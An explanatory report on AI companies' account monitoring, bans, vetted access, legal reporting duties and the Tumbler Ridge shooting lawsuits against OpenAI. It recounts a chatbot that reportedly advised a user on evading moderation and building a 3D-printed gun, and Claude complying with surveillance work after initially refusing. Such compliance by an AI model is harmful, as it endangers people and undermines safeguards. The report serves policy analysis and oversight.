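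Investigators can also follow an account to material that never passed through the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute's website listed famous academics as its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT had written none of the site's articles, so a filter could have blocked the posts without anyone discovering the institute.

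### OpenAI's procedure

According to an account of its monitoring that OpenAI published in April 2026, its automated systems analyse users' behaviour as well as what they write. Its tools include classifiers, hash matching, reasoning models and blocklists. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, can assess longer or more ambiguous exchanges. Blocklists contain items, such as terms or web addresses, that the company already associates with misuse.

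Blocklists, like hashes, match only material that someone has already identified. Classifiers and reasoning models can detect new material, but they make more mistakes, which is one reason OpenAI has people check the results.

Those reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits their access to user information and has them work in secure systems. Staff investigate a few cases more deeply and rate the risk using structured criteria. Such criteria lead reviewers to ask the same questions about every case, so the outcome depends less on who reads it. OpenAI has not listed the questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gives to, say, a named victim or access to a gun. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

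When reviewers confirm a violation that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately and tries to detect any new accounts the user opens. OpenAI itself reviews appeals.

### Responses short of a ban

The measures that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 add some steps between refusing one request and banning the user. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will become more cautious with information that could be misused, so two people could ask the same question and get different answers. OpenAI also announced that it will automatically end chats that fixate on violence and may then pause the user's account.

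OpenAI can take these steps without waiting for a human reviewer. They also harm a wrongly suspected user much less than a ban would, so OpenAI can reasonably take them on weaker evidence. But it has not defined the warning signs and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably. It has also not said how many chats it has ended or accounts it has paused. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may include some of these figures.

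Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. It is working on similar alerts for account pauses.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's parental alerts. It reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. The test did not cover violence, and new accounts have little history to monitor, though a system shouldn't need much history to notice an explicit statement.

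### Three confirmed operations

Companies treat organised hackers and propagandists differently from a lone user who talks about violence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates leads from the company's detection tools, partners or public information. The team studies what the users did, tries to identify them and bans their accounts. It uses the findings to improve the company's safeguards and shares those findings with governments and other partners where relevant. Anthropic can contact the authorities about such a case even if nobody's life is in immediate danger.

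One of the largest cyber cases in Anthropic's 2026 collection involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. Anthropic detected several clusters of accounts using Claude to find stolen or exposed passwords, explore victims' networks and extract data. The attackers took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted government authorities, industry partners and victims.

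Anthropic does not say when it first noticed the hackers or when it banned them. The attacks were very fast. In one, the hackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who opened the case the next morning would have been too late to help that company, though a ban could still have protected later victims.

In the second case, according to Anthropic, a French advertising agency called LKM Company ran about 70 fake local news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X. It used a single Claude account to rewrite real news stories with different political slants for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when several sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and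 the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. It later banned the account and the organisation behind it, and shared identifying details with other companies.

The network's operators had set up most of the fake commenting accounts in June and July 2025, so detection took roughly two or three months. Anthropic does not date the ban, but its collection covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which implies that at least eleven weeks passed between the first signs and the ban. The delay probably did little damage, since most of the articles attracted almost no readers.

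The third operation lasted longer and reached more people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that users in Iran invented seven journalists and used their names to offer real publications articles about the US-Iran conflict. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 published or republished articles across about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI banned the accounts and, as Bot Mutiny noted, informed the relevant authorities.

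The earliest of these articles appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans, so the campaign ran for about 15 months. OpenAI may have taken much less time to detect it, because the users could have started with other tools and turned to ChatGPT later.

In all three cases, monitoring found activity that single messages would probably not have revealed. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones rather than typical ones. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and nobody knows how many others used ChatGPT in that time.

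### Harm before the ban

Monitoring sometimes catches misuse early. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The system was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its more intrusive functions on real targets. An AI company can see an influence operation while it is being planned and written, whereas a social media company usually sees it only once the posts are circulating.

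A ban can also come too late to prevent harm. A consultant in Mali relied mainly on Claude to engineer a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The platform lets state intelligence staff produce a dossier on any phone number and does not require a court order. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further design work but did not affect the surveillance, because the finished platform runs on local computers with a local AI model.

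Filters might not have prevented this, since much of the work was software engineering that many honest companies also do. With biological weapons, however, a single completed project could kill a great many people, and banning the user afterwards would not undo that. The argument for monitoring accounts is therefore weakest when it is used to justify removing filters from the most dangerous subjects.

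Monitoring can at least improve the filters for later users. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk users now stood out by how they organised the model's work rather than by their technical skill. It then updated its classifiers and probes to look for the behaviour it had found.

### Users who come back

A banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Unless the company can link the new account to the old one, monitoring has to start again with no history. In the calculation above, the user's probability would fall from 62 per cent back to 1 in 10,000.

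One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake news in support of a political party. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the user to try again, so it has built detection around the operation's habits rather than its account names. The user's software always asked for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions, and a pattern like that can identify the user on a new account until they change it.

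Banned users also move between companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports a second round of bans against a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024. The operators had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work, in which case each company sees only part of the pattern.

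Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information. Anthropic found the Kenyan tweet writer after OpenAI warned it about a returning user on OpenAI's platform. But a warning helps only if the receiving company can recognise the same person, and many of these users hide their location and register with foreign phone numbers.

Stolen accounts are harder still, because the suspicious activity appears under an innocent customer's name. Software connects to a model with an API key, a code that identifies the customer to the AI company. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist collected other people's exposed keys and used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist mixed these requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. At least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list suffered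 a break-in. Banning the account attached to a stolen key would have cut off its legitimate owner, and the activist could have switched to another key.

### Stored conversations and human readers

To see a pattern that develops over months, a company has to keep conversations, or at least summaries of them, for that long. Keeping them raises privacy objections even if nobody ever misuses the records. A company that deletes conversations quickly can still filter each message, but it loses much of the evidence that makes monitoring accounts worthwhile.

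People also have to read at least some of what the company keeps, and an account takes longer to read than a message. Suppose software flags one account in a thousand on a service with a million users, and a reviewer needs half an hour for each. That comes to 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. Summaries written by a model reduce the reading, but they can omit the detail that shows that a violent passage is part of a novel.

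Even when the company has all the conversations, its systems may not act on them. Anthropic found that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against Chinese security officials who used Claude to monitor dissidents. In one case, Claude refused to write a report but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

### Vetted access

Another approach is *vetted access*, in which a company verifies who a user is and why they need the model before they start, then blocks fewer of their requests for dual-use work, which can serve good or bad ends. Anthropic follows this principle by offering Fable for general use and Mythos to approved organisations.

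In the calculation above, ten suspicious requests raised the chance that a user was an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to about 9 per cent. If the checks are good enough that only one approved user in a million is an attacker, the same ten requests raise the chance to only about 0.1 per cent, so the company can let the work continue.

This kind of vetting assesses the person rather than each message. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owners' permission to find their weaknesses, can prove what they do once instead of having to make every question sound innocent. The company makes fewer decisions, but each one matters more, because an honest applicant it rejects loses access to a whole class of answers and a dishonest one it approves gains that access.

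None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's 2026 collection involved Fable or Mythos. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable had been public only since June and the cases end in August. The attackers also had other Claude models, which were evidently good enough for many of their purposes.

Background checks can mislead as well. One of the hackers in the ShinyHunters case claimed to have received $2,000 and $5,000 through official reward programmes for reporting security flaws, from two companies that the same hacker had broken into and extorted. In another case, Anthropic traced an espionage operation to a group in China that included two computing students, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. Honest applicants would also offer paid reports and relevant work experience as evidence.

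Thieves also have reason to target approved users' accounts. Anthropic reports that criminals try to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group failed, but anyone who stole an approved customer's key could gain that customer's permissions. A company that blocks less for approved users therefore has more reason to watch their accounts for sudden changes in behaviour.

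## What the law already requires companies to report

Most of what AI companies do about dangerous users is voluntary. US federal law doesn't require them to filter requests, close accounts or tell the police that a user has threatened someone. It does require them to report sexual crimes against children. *Digital Dog Sniffers* (Park, 2025), a legal study of such reporting laws, found no federal duty on online services to report any other kind of suspected crime by their users. Canada's Bill C-34 and other proposals would add duties, but they are not yet law.

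### Crimes against children

Under the PROTECT Our Children Act of 2008, a company that actually knows of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline. The centre must then make the report available to the police. OpenAI says its reports can include information about the user and the child, along with the illegal material itself.

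The word "apparent" matters because reviewers often cannot tell how old the person in an image is. ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), a law firm's note on *United States v. Lowers*, explains that a federal appeals court read the word broadly, to cover images that look like abuse material but may turn out not to be. Federal law also protects companies from liability for mistaken reports, except in extreme cases such as intentional misconduct.

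Companies that knowingly fail to report face fines. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the maximum fine for a service with at least 100 million monthly users from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure, and from $300,000 to $1 million for repeated failures. It also lengthened the time companies must keep the contents of a report from 90 days to a year.

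The same Act added child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors to the offences companies must report. Enticement can consist entirely of text, so a user who asks a chatbot to help write messages luring a child may now trigger a report without uploading an image.

OpenAI's reports have risen steeply:

| Period | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
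| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports grew 79-fold in the first year, but the pieces of content in them grew 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025, so some of the increase in reports may come from how OpenAI divides material between them. In the second year, both numbers rose by about 69 per cent.

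Neither column shows the number of offenders or victims, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user, report the same image each time it appears, and file supplemental reports when it learns more about a serious case.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes that ChatGPT accepts uploaded images and that OpenAI reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads of it. A growing service with more ways to upload files would produce more reports even if its users behaved no worse. The wider legal duty may also have contributed, since it took effect in May 2024, near the end of the first period in the table. Sora, OpenAI's video app, came out in September 2025, so it cannot explain the first jump. The totals do not show how much of the rise comes from better detection and how much from more abuse.

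OpenAI is still a small source of reports. Park notes that the CyberTipline received more than 36 million in 2023, over 90 per cent of them from Facebook, Instagram, Google, WhatsApp and Snapchat.

### Threats to life in the European Union

The European Union's reporting duty extends to violence. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a past, ongoing or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk, so it matters a good deal whether Article 18 covers chatbots.

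It is unclear whether ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, which stores information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT keeps a user's past conversations, including any message that contains a threat, which looks like hosting. But people mainly send such messages to get an answer, and OpenAI's own model writes the replies.

OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* follows Articles 15 and 24 of the EU's Digital Services Act, so the company accepts that at least part of its service falls under the Act. This does not settle whether Article 18's reporting duty for hosting services covers private chats, because Article 15 also applies to services that host nothing and parts of Article 24 apply to search engines. Even if Article 18 covers chatbots, the Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so a company would have to report only what it came to know about.

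### Disclosure in an emergency

In the United States, the main law on disclosing private messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids communications services to disclose what their users write, with some exceptions. In an emergency, a company may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay (U.S. Code, 2010). *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, describes OpenAI's disclosure policy as consistent with the Act.

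Congress has made this exception easier to use. *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* of the U.S. Code records that the 2001 version required a reasonable belief in an *immediate* danger, while the current version requires only a good-faith belief and omits "immediate". OpenAI's threshold for referrals is therefore stricter than the law requires, and the company could refer more cases under current law as long as it believed each was an emergency that could not wait.

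When misuse doesn't endanger anyone's life, as is often the case with hacking and fraud, a company needs a different exception to give the user's messages to the police. One exception allows disclosure to protect the company's own rights or property. Another covers evidence of a crime that the company obtained "inadvertently", which poorly describes evidence found by scanning conversations for crime.

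The Act also bars lawsuits against companies for disclosures that it authorises. Its emergency exception allows companies to report threats but does not require them to. A company therefore faces fairly low legal risk under the Act whether it reports a threat in good faith or decides not to report it.

Each year the Attorney General must report to Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures about, and summarise the basis for disclosure in investigations that closed without charges. A referral to the FBI should count because the FBI is part of the Justice Department, but Anthropic's report to local police in Florida would not.

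Companies have no general duty to publish their own reporting totals. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say how many users the company had reported to the police. The figure of more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 was disclosed voluntarily.

All of this assumes that a law from 1986 covers chatbots. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that it does. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of those communications. A prompt is much like a search query, and Pfefferkorn argues that the model's reply counts as contents too. Speakers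 on a panel summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie also thought that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

The federal government seems to agree that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot conversations, since Homeland Security investigators cited it when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an earlier application about email. The statute also leaves room for doubt, because some of its protections for stored data apply only if the company is not allowed to look at the contents for any purpose beyond storage and processing. A company that uses conversations to train its models may not meet that condition. If the Act did not apply, companies would be freer to hand over conversations, because its ban on disclosure would not apply either.

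### Requests from the police

The Stored Communications Act requires police to have stronger legal grounds to obtain more sensitive data. They can get a user's name, address, payment details and login times with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. For most other account records, they need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing investigation. For recent messages, they need a warrant, which requires probable cause.

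The Act lets the police obtain some older messages without a warrant, provided they notify the user. Most technology companies stopped accepting such requests after a federal appeals court ruled in 2010, in *United States v. Warshak*, that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for the text of conversations, whatever their age. It also requires the police to identify the account unambiguously and specify the period the request covers. Police can ask it to preserve data for 90 days while they seek an order, and can renew the request once.

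Other rules apply abroad. An Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law. Police from other countries must usually go through their own government and a legal assistance treaty, which can be slow.

To get data without an order in an emergency, the police have to describe the danger, explain how the data would help avert it and show why there is no time to get a warrant.

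OpenAI's published counts show rapid growth from a low base:

| Period | Requests for account records | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 requests for account records, 62 of the 75 requests for conversations, and one of the ten emergency requests. The company does not give its reasons, so the other nine emergency requests may have been weak, incomplete or about users it could not identify. The table leaves out national security requests, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI gave a range of 0 to 249 for the same period.

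These are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI promises to notify users before it gives their data to a government that has demanded it, unless notice is illegal or could be dangerous, but it does not mention referrals in that promise.

The 2025 Homeland Security warrant was unusual because investigators knew what the user had typed but not who the user was, and asked OpenAI to find the account. Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account from a prompt could probably also list everyone who had entered it, including people with innocent reasons. Google faced a similar problem with warrants covering every phone that had been near a crime scene. Once it began to comply, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer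 them.

### Why companies need not search

The 2008 Act states that companies have no duty to monitor users or search their messages, and a company that never looks for abuse material will rarely have any to report. Companies that scan uploads do so by choice, and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution is one reason to leave that choice to them.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The police usually need a warrant to search private messages, and courts generally exclude evidence from an unlawful search. These limits do not apply to private parties. If a company searches its own servers for its own reasons and tells the police what it found, the police can usually use the information.

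A private search can become a government search if the state is involved closely enough. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules let railways choose whether to give their workers. The Court found enough government involvement because the rules strongly encouraged the tests, overrode contracts and state laws that stood in the way, and entitled the regulator to some of the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) explains.

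If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for threats, a defendant could argue that the company had acted on the government's behalf and searched millions of people without a warrant or any grounds for suspicion. If the court agreed, it might exclude the conversation from the trial, along with evidence the police found by following it up. The law could then make it harder to convict some of the dangerous people it was meant to catch. The government could respond that courts allow searches without a warrant in some emergencies and sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search.

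The existing duty to report has survived such challenges. According to Park, every federal appeals court that has ruled on the question treats companies that scan by choice as private parties, even though the law requires them to report what they find. The Ninth Circuit wrote, "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." Wisconsin's supreme court also held, in a ruling reproduced on FindLaw, that Google had acted as a private party when it scanned a user's files.

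The law is unclear about requirements that fall between a duty to report and a duty to search. The Congressional Research Service warned that, after *Skinner*, strong incentives to search might be enough to make a company an agent of the government. Park studied an expired bill on drug offences that would have required companies to report what they knew and forbidden them to deliberately blind themselves to obvious violations. Park thought the bill would push companies into large-scale automated searches, but expected courts to keep treating them as private parties.

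After a company voluntarily searches a user's files, the police can repeat what the company did, but they generally need a warrant to go further. Federal appeals courts disagree about cases in which software matches a file's hash to known abuse material and no employee opens the file. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits let the police open it without a warrant, partly because hash matches are reliable. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant because looking at an image reveals more than the match did.

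The Fourth Circuit took this position in *Lowers*, the 2026 case that also defined "apparent". Google told users in its terms that it might scan their files, but the court held that accepting those terms did not give the police the same access. The defendant's conviction still stood because investigators had found the evidence through later steps only remotely connected to the unlawful search.

Similar limits may apply to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives the reports. The Tenth Circuit ruled in 2016 that the center is a governmental body for these purposes, and the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner reports that the Second Circuit has since agreed.

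In the Wisconsin case, a Google employee had already viewed the files, so the police only repeated a private search. AI companies would probably gain the same legal advantage if an employee read each conversation before the company referred it. Human review probably matters even more for threats than for known abuse images, because a classifier's score for a violent message is only a guess about its meaning.

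### Reports about the company's own systems

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to state authorities. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, where fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

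These incidents mostly concern failures of the developer's own systems. Under SB 53, they include cases where losing control of a model causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers report them to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also inform a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

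A user's actions can also count as a critical safety incident, but only in extreme cases, such as when a model's expert help with a biological weapon leads to a catastrophe. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Describing plans for a shooting to a chatbot is not in itself a critical safety incident. Even if SB 53 had been in force in June 2025, it would not have required OpenAI to report the account it banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

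## The case for a duty to report threats

No law required OpenAI to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors and victims' families argue in court that the company had a duty to do so anyway. The province's premier, David Eby, wants a national rule for such cases.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, a user described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and staff reviewed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes about a dozen employees discussing whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but decided not to alert the police.

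On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then shot dead five children aged 12 or 13 and a teacher's aide at the town's secondary school before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the attack. Once the police released the attacker's name, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed.

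Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later, the company's vice-president of global policy wrote to him that the case had not met the threshold for a referral because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). She promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the cut-offs its automated systems use to flag violence.

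In April, Sam Altman apologised in a letter to the town. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest, in which a jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public and can recommend changes. The inquest's subjects include the role of AI, how the attacker got the weapons, and whether rural areas have enough mental health care (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

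Accounts differ on who decided in June 2025 not to call the police. Fortune (2026) reported that the dozen staff made the decision themselves. In April, Mother Jones (2026) reported that a safety team had grown alarmed and that company leaders had made the decision. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them.

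No court has tested that allegation. It is also compatible with much of OpenAI's account, because an investigator can find a threat credible without finding it imminent, and the plaintiffs quote no judgement about timing.

### What ChatGPT told the attacker

Until September, the public argument was mostly about the fact that OpenAI had not warned police. Then news reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and making a 3D-printed gun, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*).

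OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures do not rule out that it gave her dangerous help in response to other prompts.

The 1,800 refusals also help the plaintiffs in one respect, because each one gave the company a reason to look at the user's account. But the totals do not separate the two accounts, so they do not show how many refusals the reviewers could have seen in June 2025.

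The plaintiffs also claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version after a series of cautious answers and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. She must have written this on her second account, because OpenAI had closed the first in June. ChatGPT was therefore giving cautious answers to someone the company had already banned, and OpenAI says it did not know she was back.

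### How OpenAI changed its threshold

The wording of the threshold hardly changed. O'Leary described the old test as "credible and imminent planning" and the new one as "imminent and credible risk". The evidence OpenAI needs changed more, since a case can now qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means or timing.

Suppose that 50 per cent of people planning an attack tell the chatbot their target, 60 per cent mention a weapon and 20 per cent mention a date, each independently of the others. A rule that requires all three details would find 6 per cent of the planners (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2), while one that requires at least one detail would find 84 per cent (1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8).

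The looser rule also catches more innocent people. If 10, 20 and 5 per cent of harmless flagged users mention the same three details, respectively, perhaps in a story, the strict rule picks out 0.1 per cent of them and the loose rule about 32 per cent. OpenAI's reviewers use judgement instead of counting details, but they face the same trade-off.

O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025" if OpenAI discovered it today. People who want a legal duty can fairly take this as an admission that a usable threshold would have covered the case. However, she wrote it 16 days after the attack, when everyone knew what the user had done. In a fairer test, reviewers would apply the new criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violent content in 2025, without knowing what each user went on to do. The new threshold would look sensible if they referred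 this account and 20 others, but much less sensible if they referred 20,000 others.

It is also unclear when the criteria changed. CP24 reported that, according to Eby, OpenAI told his government that the police would have heard about the user if the new thresholds had been in place before the killings. But O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so at least some of it probably came before February. If the new criteria were already in use by then, OpenAI had not applied them to accounts it had banned earlier. A law that covered only new flags would also miss those accounts.

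### Why leave less to the company?

When someone announces a plan for violence on social media, any reader can call the police. When someone describes the plan in a private conversation with a chatbot, the company's reviewer may be the only other person who reads it. In that case, nobody else can report the threat if the company doesn't.

The police may also be better able than the company to judge how serious a warning is. They can check whether the person has access to guns, ask the family, and look for earlier complaints. CP24 reported that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had also created an online game simulating a massacre in a shopping mall. A violent chat and a violent game may look like fantasy, even when considered together, but an investigator who knows about both has more reason to visit.

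On this view, a company should report a user if it thinks the police should check on them, even if it is not confident that the user is dangerous. But a check by armed officers is a serious matter for the person being checked, and this reasoning could justify reporting many people.

The other main argument is about accountability. OpenAI sets its own threshold for reporting threats, changes it at will and applies it in private, with little legal risk under the Stored Communications Act whether or not it reports. Its commercial interests may differ from the public's, because a company known for calling the police may lose users, while a decision not to report usually stays secret unless someone dies.

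A legal duty to report threats could give the people who read the conversations more influence within the company. If the plaintiffs' account is right, OpenAI's investigators lost an argument to colleagues responsible for the company's image. If the law had required a report, the investigators could have replied that the company had no choice.

Eby argues that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own thresholds and that all of them should use the same one. A common threshold would matter most for users who move between services, as this attacker told ChatGPT she would. But it would bring consistency only if companies also looked for threats with similar care, since a company that reviews very few conversations will rarely find one it has to report.

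### The duty of therapists

Therapists face a similar conflict between confidentiality and safety, and many US states have placed a legal duty on them. The duty stems from a 1969 killing. A student at the University of California, Berkeley told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they held him only briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

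Her parents sued. American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, but it makes exceptions for certain special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient is one of them. If a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

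Other states adopted their own versions, and some permit therapists to give a warning but don't require it. California later narrowed its rule so that a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

Chatbot companies resemble therapists in some ways. People tell chatbots things they would tell few others, and OpenAI already asks mental health experts to help with difficult cases. OpenAI's written record may be more complete than a therapist's notes, since it contains the user's exact words over months. Canada's Bill C-34 defines a chatbot service partly by its ability to simulate a lasting relationship, including one that resembles "therapeutic support".

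But a therapist has met the patient, knows their name and history, and can ask what they meant. If the answer is worrying, the therapist can arrange another appointment, change the treatment or begin the process of sending the patient to hospital. A reviewer at an AI company has text from a stranger, who may be writing a thriller or trying to shock the AI. The reviewer usually cannot ask, and the company may not know the person's real name or town.

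The *Tarasoff* standard would also be hard to apply to reviewers of chatbot conversations. When a court decides what a therapist should have realised, it can ask other therapists how a competent colleague would have assessed the patient. Reviewers do not belong to a comparable profession. A court could hold a company to its own written criteria, but companies would then have a reason to keep those criteria vague.

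The facts of *Tarasoff* are a poor fit for the demand for police reports, because the psychologist did tell the police. Nobody warned the victim, and a chatbot company often does not know who the victim might be. A duty to tell only the police would not have helped Tarasoff, although in other cases the police may be the only people who can find out who is at risk.

The comparison is most convincing when an employee has read the conversation, believes the threat and can tell whom it concerns, and much less convincing when software has assigned a high score to a violent paragraph. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees had read the conversations, which helps the plaintiffs. The full record could settle whether those conversations identified a victim clearly enough for a rule like California's to apply.

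### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia sued separately that month. Its central claim is the same, that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Eby blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

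The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. To win on the failure to warn, they must persuade the court that the company owed them a duty of care, that a careful company would have told the police, and that the failure contributed to their injuries. They are not asking the court to enforce a fixed reporting threshold, so if they win, other companies would have to guess from one judgment how a court might view their next case.

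OpenAI denies that it has the same "special duty to warn" as a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That wording closely follows the narrower version of the *Tarasoff* rule. The argument became public on 7 December, in a less redacted version of a motion to dismiss the company had filed weeks earlier. OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by mid-September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

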